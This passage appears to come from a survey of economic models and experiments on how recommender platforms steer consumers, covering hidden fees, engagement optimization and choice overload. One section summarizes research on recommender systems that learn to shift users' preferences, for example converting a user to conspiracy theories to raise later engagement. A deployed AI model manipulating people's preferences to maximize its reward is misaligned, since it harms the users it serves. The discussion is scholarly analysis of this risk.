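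The same buyer faces a greater risk from perceived-value-based steering (Proposition 5). If the platform filters out everything she would refuse, she buys every time. Her average loss per purchase stays the same, so she loses 0.68 per offer instead of 0.05. A product that looks worth *w* to her is really worth *w*/2 − 1 on average, so even one that looks worth 2 is worth nothing on average. She starts to gain only when the platform shows nothing that looks worth less than about 1.5, which leaves roughly one product in 160. A buyer who buys reasonably gains from perceived-value-based steering of any strength, as long as prices don't change.

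### Buyers who see through the steering

A fully rational buyer knows how the platform chooses and takes that into account. She gains from value-based and perceived-value-based steering. According to Proposition 2, she gains even from perfect mistake-based steering if there are enough products.

The reason is that the platform makes her mistake predictable. When it picks a product at random, her mistake has a standard deviation of 1. When it picks the one she overrates most out of 1,000, her mistake averages about 3.2, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. She can subtract 3.2 from the value she sees and estimate the true value much better than she could for a random product. The estimate improves further with more products. If the average product is worth 0, her gain per offer rises from 0.28 with a random product towards 0.40, which is what she would get if she could see true values.

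The naive buyer's gain falls from 0.28 to nearly zero under the same steering. Without steering, the naive and rational buyers would have made the same purchases. So a person can lose heavily without being bad at judging products, because she doesn't realize that the platform chose the product to exploit her errors. The rational buyer can protect herself only if she knows the platform's method, roughly how many products it searched and how her own errors are distributed. The result also depends on very large errors being rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Otherwise, the largest error would remain hard to predict.

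### When prices respond

So far the platform could not change the price. In Proposition 6, it can set whatever price earns the most, in a market with many products and perfect information about the buyer. From here on, a product's value means what it is worth to the buyer before subtracting the price, and products cost nothing to make.

Suppose the platform has found a product that is truly worth 10 to a customer. It doesn't know how she misjudges this product, so it expects her perceived value to be around 10, give or take 1. The most profitable price is about 8.4, at which she buys 94 per cent of the time. The platform leaves her a gain of 1.6 because it doesn't want to lose a large sale if she underrates the product. Now suppose the platform has instead found a product that she overrates by 10, and the average product is worth 0. Her perceived value is again around 10, give or take 1,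 so the best price and her chance of buying are the same. But she now pays 8.4 for something worth about 0.1 on average.

Under perceived-value-based steering, the platform knows that a product looks worth 10 to a consumer and charges her 10. If the average product is worth 0, one that looks worth 10 is actually worth 5 on average, so she loses 5 on average. This part of the proposition assumes that products that look better are also more overrated on average, which is true of most kinds of random error.

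Price changes also remove the benefit in the life-insurance case. Mistake-based steering may still lead to sales that create value, but the seller takes more than that value through the price, so even a buyer who used to refuse too often ends up worse off.

The table condenses the results that Heidhues and colleagues tabulate for naive buyers.

| Platform's information | Weak steering, fixed prices | Strong steering, fixed prices | Strong steering, prices respond |
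|---|---|---|---|
| True value | Helps if she buys reasonably, otherwise harms | Helps | Helps |
| Mistakes | Helps if she buys reasonably, otherwise harms | Harms if she refrains reasonably, otherwise helps | Harms |
| Perceived value | Helps if she buys reasonably, otherwise harms | Helps if she buys reasonably, otherwise could do either | Harms |

### Is most online steering mistake-based?

How much these results matter in practice depends on the information that platforms use to steer people. Heidhues and colleagues argue that much real steering is mistake-based, though they call their conclusions about real practices "somewhat speculative". Their main evidence is A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that earns more. For example, Microsoft's search engine Bing moved some text from the body of its advertisements to their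 titles and gained more than $100 million a year in revenue. The products and the information were the same in both versions, so in their view Microsoft could learn from the test only how to influence people's mistakes.

That inference is weaker than it seems, because a clearer title may help a hurried user notice an advertisement that suits her. In the model, she then underrates the product less, so her mistake has changed but she is better off. Even if the Bing test is about mistakes, it doesn't show whether the users who clicked were overrating the products. Bing was also choosing a layout for everybody, which differs from finding the product that a particular person will overrate, although the result did affect how it ranked advertisements.

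Their other examples come closer to steering an individual, but they mostly show what is possible, and none shows how common such steering is. Some companies offer to match advertisements to the user's local weather, which could exploit people who buy for today's weather and regret it later. Google showed advertisements for fraudulent investments to people who searched for "high-return investment". Uber applied for a patent on predicting whether a user is drunk, though the application isn't evidence that Uber does this. Spotify developed software that infers a listener's mood from speech.

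Heidhues and colleagues also infer that many buyers must be naive. They reason that rational buyers would discount whatever mistake-based steering showed them, so companies would stop investing in it. This assumes that companies do invest in mistake-based steering, which is the point in dispute.

In slides for a 2022 workshop, Heidhues and colleagues remarked that the type of steering can't be identified from data on consumer behaviour, so one has to look at what platforms do. A purchase alone shows only that the product looked good enough, but a buyer who overrated it is more likely to return it, complain or never buy it again. Platforms hold these records and could use them for the value-based steering that Heidhues and colleagues find hard to imagine in their paper, though whether platforms do so is an empirical question.

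Choices can also reveal true values when a person compares similar products. On a hot day a shopper may overrate every swimsuit by about the same amount, so the one she picks is probably the one she likes best. But her choices can mislead an algorithm that compares her interest in swimsuits with her interest in winter coats or loans.

There is better evidence that platforms promote what sells to similar people than that they target mistakes. This is perceived-value-based steering, which responds to both a product's true value and buyers' mistakes about it, in unknown proportions. It helps buyers if prices are fixed and they buy reasonably. The case for harm therefore depends less on proving that platforms target mistakes than on showing that people's ordinary purchases are bad for them, or that prices rise to match what people will pay.

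### Hidden prices and why competition may not remove them

Sellers can make products look cheaper than they are, which is one reason to expect bad purchases. Suppose the average product is worth −0.5 to a buyer after all charges. If she sees the full price, she buys 36 per cent of random offers and gains 0.08 per offer. If sellers move one unit of the price into fees she doesn't notice, she buys 64 per cent and loses 0.05 per offer, although the total price is the same. Proposition 1 of Heidhues and colleagues shows more generally that when the average product isn't worth buying and the hidden price is large enough, people no longer buy reasonably, though they still refrain reasonably.

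A firm that exposes a competitor's hidden fees may not win its customers, as Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. In their example, a room costs a hotel $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the advertised price down to $80. A rival could charge $100 with free extras and warn everyone about the first hotel's charges. But a guest who heeds the warning can take the $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing a mobile phone and coming by taxi. Even counting the inconvenience as $10, the total is $90, which is less than the rival's $100. The warning helps the guest and costs the first hotel money, but it brings the rival no business. Gabaix and Laibson call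 this the "curse of debiasing".

The outcome depends on how many guests are myopic, meaning they ignore the extras when they book. A hotel that charges $20 for extras sells them only to myopic guests. At $10 it would sell them to everyone, since the price would be no more than the cost of avoiding them. So the high, hidden charge is more profitable if more than half of guests are myopic. In general the threshold is *e*/*p̄*, where *e* is the cost of avoiding the extras and *p̄* is the most a hotel can charge for them.

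If 60 per cent of guests are myopic and competition is perfect, the room costs $88 and the hotels make no profit. Myopic guests pay $108 in total. The others pay $88 and bear $10 in inconvenience, so they end up $10 better off than the myopic guests, at the myopic guests' expense. Society's only loss is the effort guests spend avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide, an average of $4 per guest. This loss grows as more people learn to avoid the charges, until so few are myopic that hotels stop hiding the charges.

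Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers learn to avoid add-on fees, paying fewer of them the longer they have held an account. They expect companies to eventually stop hiding any particular fee, but they expect hidden fees to persist in the market as a whole because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and companies invent new fees.

A platform can profit from hidden fees without knowing anything about the individual buyer. Products that conceal part of their price often pay higher commissions, so a platform that ranks by commission promotes products that people overrate. Ranking by commission can also raise prices generally. *Intermediation and Steering* (Teh and Wright, 2022) models an informed intermediary that considers both commissions and prices when it recommends a seller. In this model, commissions and prices both rise, and prices are higher when more sellers compete.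 Buyers benefit from the intermediary only if searching on their own would be difficult enough.

### Products that look good for long enough

In the models so far, the buyer either never discovers her mistake or discovers it too late to matter. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), she learns as she uses the product. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that they show no sign of being bad at first. For example, a mobile game might have attractive graphics and easy early levels, but later pressure players to spend money.

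Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the platform offers one at a time. Users pay what they think the product is worth, which is the probability they assign to its being good. Bad news eventually exposes a bad product, but if the product is glossy, no bad news arrives until the gloss wears off. Users know that gloss exists but can't tell which products have it, while a platform with enough data on similar users can.

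Suppose half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. A user starts by paying 0.50 for a product. As time passes without bad news, she becomes more confident and pays more, up to 0.67. If the product is glossy, she is paying for something worthless. A product that the platform knows isn't glossy has a two-thirds chance of being good. It would be better for the user but riskier for the platform, because there is a one-third chance that bad news will end the sales. The platform prefers the glossy product because it never produces bad news.

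If gloss wears off quickly, the same data help the user. The platform still knows that glossy products are bad, but she will soon find out too, so it steers her towards something better. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that data raise the platform's profits in both cases, while users gain if gloss is sufficiently short-lived and lose if it is sufficiently long-lived. When gloss is long-lived, a larger catalogue can leave users worse off. If they can't tell the products apart well in advance and there are already enough of them, one more product mainly gives the platform another chance of finding a glossy one.

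In this model, gloss is a sign of low quality, whereas in Heidhues and colleagues' model, knowing that someone overrates a product reveals nothing about its true value. A platform that can detect gloss could therefore use that knowledge to protect users, but whether it does depends on how soon they would notice the deception. The model also assumes that users don't realize what the platform knows. If users are fully rational, there is a possible equilibrium in which they treat any offer other than the product they already rate highest as a trick, and the platform can't use its information at all.

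### Recommendations that mislead rational buyers

A platform can recommend products that people regret buying even when those people aren't naive. In *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025), buyers know how often the platform recommends a product to people it doesn't suit, and they interpret its recommendations correctly. Some buyers are picky and the others are flexible. A picky buyer values the product at *v*ₕ if it suits her and at *v*ₗ if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, and only the platform knows which applies. A flexible buyer values the product at *v*ₘ, which lies between *v*ₗ and *v*ₕ. The platform charges everyone who buys through it the same price.

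Let the three values be 110, 90 and 30, and let the product cost 75 to supply. If the platform recommends the product only to the picky buyers it suits, they are willing to pay 110. But the platform can't charge them that without losing the flexible buyers, who will pay at most 90. At a price of 90, well-matched picky buyers would keep a surplus of 20 each. The platform can turn this surplus into extra sales by also recommending the product to some of the picky buyers it doesn't suit. It can do so until a recommendation is worth exactly 90 to a picky buyer, which happens when the share of badly matched picky buyers who receive one is

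β\* = (*v*ₕ − *v*ₘ)/(*v*ₘ − *v*ₗ) = (110 − 90)/(90 − 30) = 1/3.

Of every four picky buyers who follow the recommendation, three gain 20 and one loses 60. On average they gain nothing, and they know this when they buy.

With 60 picky and 90 flexible buyers, honest recommendations at a price of 90 would bring 120 sales and a profit of 1,800. Inflated recommendations bring 130 sales and a profit of 1,950. The ten extra buyers each get a product that is worth 30 to them but costs 75 to supply, which wastes 450 in total.

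The platform could instead charge picky buyers 110 for honest recommendations and let flexible buyers purchase elsewhere, such as on the seller's own website. If a buyer would pay 10 to avoid the inconvenience of the website, the seller can charge 80 there, and total profit is only 1,500. This alternative is more profitable than inflating recommendations when more than 57 per cent of buyers are picky. If all buyers were picky, or if the platform could charge each type a different price, it would have no reason to inflate recommendations.

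A platform that leaves the price to an independent seller can achieve the same result. It promises the seller a share of the profits at a price of 90. It also threatens that if the seller charges anything else, it will recommend the product to every picky buyer, which would make its recommendations worthless. In the example, the seller gets 450, the amount it could have earned on its own website, and the platform keeps 1,500.

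Unlike naive buyers, picky buyers don't lose on average, although some of them regret the purchase. But they miss the surplus of 20 that honest recommendations at the same price would have given the well-matched ones. Peitz and Sobolev find that requiring honesty can restore this surplus or can backfire by driving flexible buyers to the less convenient channel. In their model, buyers also have to know β\*, perhaps from earlier customers' reviews. If users overestimated the honesty of its recommendations, a platform could sell to more badly matched buyers, who would then lose on average.

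### Showing people what they like less

Li (2026), in *How to Mismatch Consumers*, shows that even a platform devoted to buyers might recommend someone a product that suits her worse than another in its catalogue, in order to lower prices.

A single seller with no production costs faces buyers whose values for its product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and charges 0.50. If the platform hides the product from everyone who values it between 0.65 and 0.75, the seller loses customers who made a high price attractive, and its best price falls to 0.45. The remaining buyers gain slightly more in total than the excluded buyers lose. With the best exclusion policy, consumer surplus (the true value of what people buy minus what they pay) rises by about 7 per cent, from 0.125 to 0.134. However, under a standard condition on how values are distributed, any such gain to buyers comes with fewer sales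 and a lower combined surplus for buyers and seller.

With two competing sellers, the platform can do better by showing some people only the product they like less. Suppose it wants both sellers to charge 0.33, and a buyer values the first seller's product at 0.36 and the second's at 0.80. If she saw both, she would buy the second and stay with it even if its price rose by 0.44. The platform instead shows her only the first, which she will stop buying if its price rises by more than 0.03. It shows a buyer with the opposite tastes only the second. Each seller has swapped a customer who would accept a large price rise for one who would not, so its sales are unchanged but raising its price is less profitable.

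If buyers' values for the two products are independent and evenly spread, the best policy for buyers increases their surplus by about 41 per cent compared with showing everybody both products. The share of people who buy rises from 82.8 to 88.0 per cent, even though the platform excludes some people altogether. The buyer in the example is worse off, because she gets a product she barely wants. Li also proves that a gentler policy, which mismatches each person only with a small probability, can leave every type of buyer at least as well off in expectation. A buyer who prefers one product by *d* and faces a mismatch with probability ρ is better off on average if the price falls by more than ρ*d*.

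These gains require a platform that knows everyone's values exactly and commits to its rule before sellers set their prices. Sellers must understand the rule, and buyers must be unable to find the hidden product elsewhere. The result still matters for real recommenders, because we can't conclude that people lost out from evidence that a platform showed them worse matches, unless prices would have been the same without the steering.

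Whether a platform paid per sale would want such a policy depends on how its fee is set. The policy that maximizes the number of sales raises that number by 12 per cent and lowers the price from about 0.41 to 0.27. A platform that earns a fixed amount per sale would therefore gain, while one that takes a percentage of the price would lose more than a quarter of its income.

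## Models of a platform that infers wants from behaviour

A platform can harm its users even if its managers care only about making them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose managers want to show people whatever does them the most good but can observe only how long each person stays, so the managers rely on revealed preference and treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

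The paper compares platforms that infer wants from behaviour to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl is kind if the guest loves chips, but not if she was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

### Two selves and two formulas

Each user in the model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while System 2 plans ahead. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would probably object that System 2 is another rational agent inside a psychological shell.

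The user watches one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while she still wants to watch.
- *W* is what she could have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the "span", is the chance after each item that she still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, so that she goes straight on to the next one without deciding whether to stay.

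A session has two phases. In the first, the user still wants to watch, and she gains *v̄* − *W* per item on average. After each item, she has had enough with probability 1 − *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.

In the second phase she has had enough. The items are now worth nothing to her, and each one costs her *W*. She leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to system 1. She watches one unwanted item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the two phases gives

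expected utility = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform and both figures are zero. The table shows the effect of raising *p* when *v̄* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
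| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Proposition 3.1 states that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero, at which point she is about to leave. Sessions lengthen as content becomes more moreish, so managers who experimented with it would see sessions double in length, think they were doing well, and keep raising moreishness until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some of the heaviest users of social media delete their accounts.

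She quits in time only because she knows what a visit is worth to her on average. Suppose *p* is really 0.9 but she believes it is 0.5. She expects to gain 4 from each visit but loses 4. Like the overoptimistic gym member, she has misjudged her own future behaviour, and she would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

### The same data from different content

Kleinberg and colleagues give three examples of how content might change as a platform optimizes it. In the first, quality improves. System 1 plays no part, and *v̄* and *q* rise together, so longer sessions mean happier users. In the second, only moreishness rises, as in the table. If sessions lengthen from five items to six, the user's utility could have risen from 5 to 6.2, as in the first example, or fallen from 5 to 4, as in the second.

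In the third example, more moreish items are also more enjoyable. Here *v̄* is 2 + *p*, and *W* and *q* are as before. As *p* increases, utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when *p* is 0.55 and sessions last 6.2 items. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and sessions last 14.5 items. Lengthening sessions therefore starts to harm users after a certain point, and the session data don't show where that point is. If *v̄* rose by less than 0.2 for each unit of *p*, there would be no such peak, and any moreishness would make the user worse off.

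More detailed session data wouldn't help. Swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the formulas for the lengths of the two phases have the same form. If *v̄* is 4, a visit is worth 14 when *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, but only 2 when those values are swapped, even though the average session is six items in both cases.

Engagement can also be misleading when users face no temptation. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question. If *v̄* falls from 2 to 1.3 while *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and *p* is zero, sessions double to ten items but utility falls from 5 to 3. Theorem 4.1 shows that the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or has both a longer span and a lower value per item. Theorem 4.2 shows that maximizing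 engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

How often real platforms fall into the reassuring case is an empirical question. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, which would make the reassuring case less common.

### What other data could reveal

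Platforms can also ask people how satisfied they are, but will always have far fewer survey answers than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to work out when engagement is a good guide. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower satisfaction, managers should rely less on engagement.

They also suggest comparing users' satisfaction after long and short sessions. Theorem 5.1 shows that, for long enough sessions, satisfaction rises with session length if *q* is greater than *p* and falls if *p* is greater than *q*. But this comparison can falsely reassure managers. With *v̄* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.7, a five-item session is worth 1.5 on average and a fifteen-item session 5.7, since most long sessions are long because the user stayed interested. Yet moreishness has cut the average value of a visit from 5 to 2.7. Managers would have to compare different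 versions of the site to find that out.

Managers could also ask users how long they wanted to stay. If users wanted to watch five items on average but watched nine, the four extra items imply that *p* is 0.8. But managers shouldn't try to minimize this unwanted time, because it is zero for someone who never visits, and in the third example the user is best off with some of it.

The number of visitors is informative too, because people with better alternatives stop visiting first. Suppose *W* varies evenly across the population between 0 and 2, with *v̄* = 2 and *q* = 0.8. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, the average session lengthens from five items to nine, but the share of people who visit falls from 100 to 56 per cent. Total viewing doesn't change, but managers who looked only at average session length would see an 80 per cent improvement.

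Design changes can also serve as tests. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to take over, so if many people leave at a break, the content before it was probably moreish. Suppose a platform replaces one item in ten with a break that takes as long as an item, has no value or appeal and never satisfies the user's wish to watch. The breaks raise the value of a visit from 1 to about 1.9 if *p* is 0.8, but lower it from 5 to 4.4 if *p* is zero, because then they only waste the user's time.

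Autoplay does the opposite, making system 2 less likely to regain control. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer already understanding how a break or autoplay affects people, which behavioural data alone can't show.

### How many items to show

Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to sites where people pick the next video from several previews. The user looks at the previews in random order and takes the first that appeals to system 1. If none does, the user follows system 2 and either picks the best one or leaves. If each of ten previews has a 10 per cent chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent.

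Longer menus therefore give system 2 better options but fewer chances to choose. In the paper's calculations, the number of previews that maximizes engagement tends to exceed the number that is best for users. This argument for short menus differs from Mikhalishchev's because the user here may judge every video correctly.

But the opposite can happen. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants exactly one video, *W* is 1, and each video is worth either 1.011 or 1.05 with equal probability. Each preview has a 1 per cent chance of appealing to system 1. If the platform shows one preview, she will accept even the worse video, and the average session is 1.01 videos. With two previews she is more likely to see a better video but also more likely to get drawn in afterwards, so the worse video is no longer worth the risk. If system 2 is in control and both previews are for the worse kind of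 video, she leaves at once. Her average session falls to 0.77 videos but her utility rises slightly, from 0.020 to 0.022, so a platform that maximized engagement would show her too few previews.

Users can also try to correct the platform themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models people who decide whether to start on an item but can't control how long they spend on it. Suppose someone spends nine minutes on a tempting item whenever she starts it, and five on a more rewarding one. A platform that maximizes time will keep showing her the tempting item unless she refuses it more than four-ninths of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up the small benefit it would have brought, so refusing benefits her only if she plans far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show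 disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to plan.

### Recommending what people will choose

Even if a platform's managers knew the true value of every item, recommending the most valuable ones could fail because people don't have to take the recommendation. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) begins with an author who chose the nearly four-hour film "Lawrence of Arabia" as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

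In their model, each item has an enrichment, which is its true value to the user, and a temptation, which is its pull at the moment of choice. The user also has an outside option, something she could do off the platform, which varies from one round to the next. She picks whichever available option has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is the weight she puts on enrichment. The table gives an example with λ = 0.4.

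| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Thriller | 5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Outside: social media feed | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Outside: exam revision | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |

Suppose her outside option is the social media feed. If the platform recommends the documentary, she goes to the feed and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the drama, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the drama and the thriller, she chooses the thriller and gets 5. In this model, as in Sheshinski's, an extra option can make a user worse off.

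Now suppose she should be revising for an exam. The drama would keep her from revising and lower her enrichment from 9 to 6. The documentary wouldn't tempt her, so it is best to recommend either the documentary or nothing.

Theorem 1 covers a platform that knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. Its best strategy is to recommend, in every round, the item that gives the highest expected enrichment when she chooses between it and her outside option. If the feed and revision are the only possible outside options, the platform should recommend the documentary when the chance of revision is above five-eighths, and the drama otherwise. It never has to hold back a good item for later, because rearranging any other plan to put the better items first gives the user at least as much enrichment.

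### Learning temptation from data

On real platforms, enrichment and temptation are unknown, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them from users' choices and ratings. Choices provide some information about an item's choice score, and ratings about a different mixture of enrichment and temptation. The paper assumes that ratings give more weight to enrichment because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Anwar and colleagues look for the enrichment and temptation values that best fit both kinds of data.

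The platform also has to know when people chose something outside it, and to ask them how enriching their outside options are on average. The method assumes that an outside option's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score, which is awkward because enrichment is part of the score. The assumption would also mean that the platform could learn nothing from a user's leaving about whether she left for something better or worse.

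The paper tests the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. When the items were more enriching and less tempting than the outside options, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings or even by true enrichment, because it kept users away from worse activities. When the items were more tempting and less enriching, recommending by clicks or ratings kept users from better activities. The new method did best in both cases, even when it had to estimate the values, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes.

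Anwar and colleagues then used MovieLens, a non-commercial website where people rate films and get recommendations. The dataset has 32 million ratings but doesn't record which films people saw recommended and then chose. They therefore simulated these choices, treating each sampled rating as a choice made when the user entered it and films outside the sample as outside options. They also assumed that ratings measure enrichment alone, and treated the values they estimated as the true ones for a further 50 simulated rounds.

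The new method beat recommendations based on ratings or clicks. This result was almost guaranteed, because under Theorem 1 no strategy does better on average when the platform knows the true values. No real user chose a film that the method had recommended, although the paper describes the result as evidence from "real items by real users".

Rating dates are also a poor record of when people watched films. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined about 25,000 users who joined the site between 2015 and 2018. Nearly half entered all their ratings in a single day, and more than 85 per cent did so within five days. They were mostly rating films they had already seen, so the order of their ratings is weak evidence of the order in which they chose the films.

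### Do ratings show true value better than choices do?

There are reasons to trust MovieLens ratings. The site doesn't stream films, and *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) argues that its users have no reason to misreport their opinions, since honest ratings get them better recommendations. But honest ratings can still measure true value poorly. Fan and colleagues found that people often entered several ratings within a few seconds, which suggests they weren't thinking carefully about each one.

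Ratings also depend on what the site displays. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found that people's ratings moved towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) adds that a rating can vary with the wording of the question, the person's mood and how long ago they watched or used the item. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) points out that people mostly rate what they chose to watch, which is what they expected to like. The documentary in the example would get few ratings because hardly anyone would start it.

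Even a small amount of temptation in the ratings can change the recommendation. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in the ratings, a typical value in the simulations by Anwar and colleagues. The thriller then gets 6.25 and the drama 6. A platform that treated the ratings as a measure of enrichment would recommend the thriller, although the drama is better for the user.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) provides some experimental support for asking people to reflect. In an experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on what people ideally wanted got somewhat fewer clicks than ones based on their actual preferences, but people felt better off and thought their time better spent. These benefits were self-reported, so the experiment can't show that reflective answers are closer to true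 value than choices are. Ratings are still useful because they have different errors from clicks, and a platform that uses both can at least detect when they disagree.

### Systems that change the preferences they are judged by

In the models so far, recommendations affect what people choose and how they rate it, but not what they really want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models systems that can change a person's preferences. In its main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him one, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. After three, the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the total score over three or more rounds will convert him.

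Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time have a similar incentive to change users' preferences, because each click depends on the preferences the user has at that moment. Training rewards whatever raises later engagement, including changes that make the user easier to engage, even if nobody intends them.

Making the system more short-sighted removes its incentive to convert Bob, since the first conspiracy theory scores badly. But a short-sighted system will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust in the platform later. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

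The difficulty is deciding which version of a person should judge the system. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and all have serious flaws.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in preferences the person would have outgrown |
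| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
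| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

Even a system that serves someone's initial preferences can change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

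The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. This protects Bob from conversion, but the only policy that passes in his case is to do nothing.

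Doing nothing seems right for Bob but might not be for someone else. If the system could offer music lessons that a child would hate at first and later love, the scores could be the same as in Bob's case, but many parents would want it to offer the lessons. The cases differ in whether we consider the change of preference legitimate, which the scores don't measure.

These toy examples don't show how much real recommenders change what people want. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every version of the person's preferences and how they change. A real platform would have to estimate both from clicks and ratings that its own recommendations had influenced.

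## Laboratory and online experiments on menus, pressure and paternalism

In models of a well-meaning designer, the case for a short menu depends on how fast people's mistakes increase as the menu grows. The best-known experiment on long menus, published by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000, measured whether people bought anything, not how many mistakes they made. They set up a tasting table in an upscale American grocery store, with six exotic jams on some days and 24 on others, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off. Of the shoppers who stopped at the small display, 30 per cent bought a jam, compared with 3 per cent at the large one.

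More people stopped at the large display, and they may have been less serious buyers. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, therefore prefer to count everyone who could have stopped. By that measure, 12 per cent bought at the small display and 2 per cent at the large one, which is still a large difference. Psychologists call this kind of harm from a long menu "choice overload".

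Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Is less always more?* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that Benjamin Scheibehenne's team asked 598 people to choose among restaurants, charities and music downloads. Scheibehenne also tried to replicate earlier studies directly, and some of those attempts failed. In 2010 he and two co-authors combined 63 experiments from 50 papers. The average effect of a longer menu was about zero, but the results varied widely. Alexander Chernev and co-authors reviewed 99 experiments in 2015 and concluded that overload is real under certain conditions. It is more likely when the decision is hard (because of a time limit, for example), the options are difficult to compare, people are unsure what they prefer, or they aren't committed to buying.

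### Does familiarity with the products prevent overload?

Mikhalishchev's model predicts that people who know the products well can handle more options, because they misjudge each one less. Chernev's finding about options that are hard to compare fits this prediction. The finding about uncertain preferences doesn't seem to fit the model, in which people who misjudge their own tastes need options that are more alike rather than fewer options.

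The conflict may come from how Chernev and co-authors define uncertainty about preferences. Their definition covers both how much people know about a type of product and whether they have an ideal version of it in mind. A novice wine buyer counts as uncertain if she can't tell a good bottle from a bad one (a product error) or doesn't know whether she likes dry wine (a taste error). Many of the experiments also measured satisfaction, confidence or the decision to buy nothing, which the model doesn't cover. So the meta-analysis gives the prediction about familiarity some indirect support, but it can't separate the two errors. A cleaner test would be to teach some people about the products, let others discover their tastes by sampling, and vary the length of the menu for both groups.

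### Overload that the usual test misses

Most studies test for overload by checking whether people choose nothing more often from a long menu than from a short one. Dean and colleagues argue that this test is too demanding, because without overload a longer menu should make people much less likely to choose nothing. In the jam study, 88 per cent of shoppers bought nothing when there were six jams. If each jam appeals to people independently, 24 jams are like four tables of six, and the share who find nothing they like should fall to 0.88⁴, or about 60 per cent. Roughly 40 per cent of shoppers should then have bought jam. If only 20 per cent had done so, the long menu would have seemed a success despite a good deal of overload.

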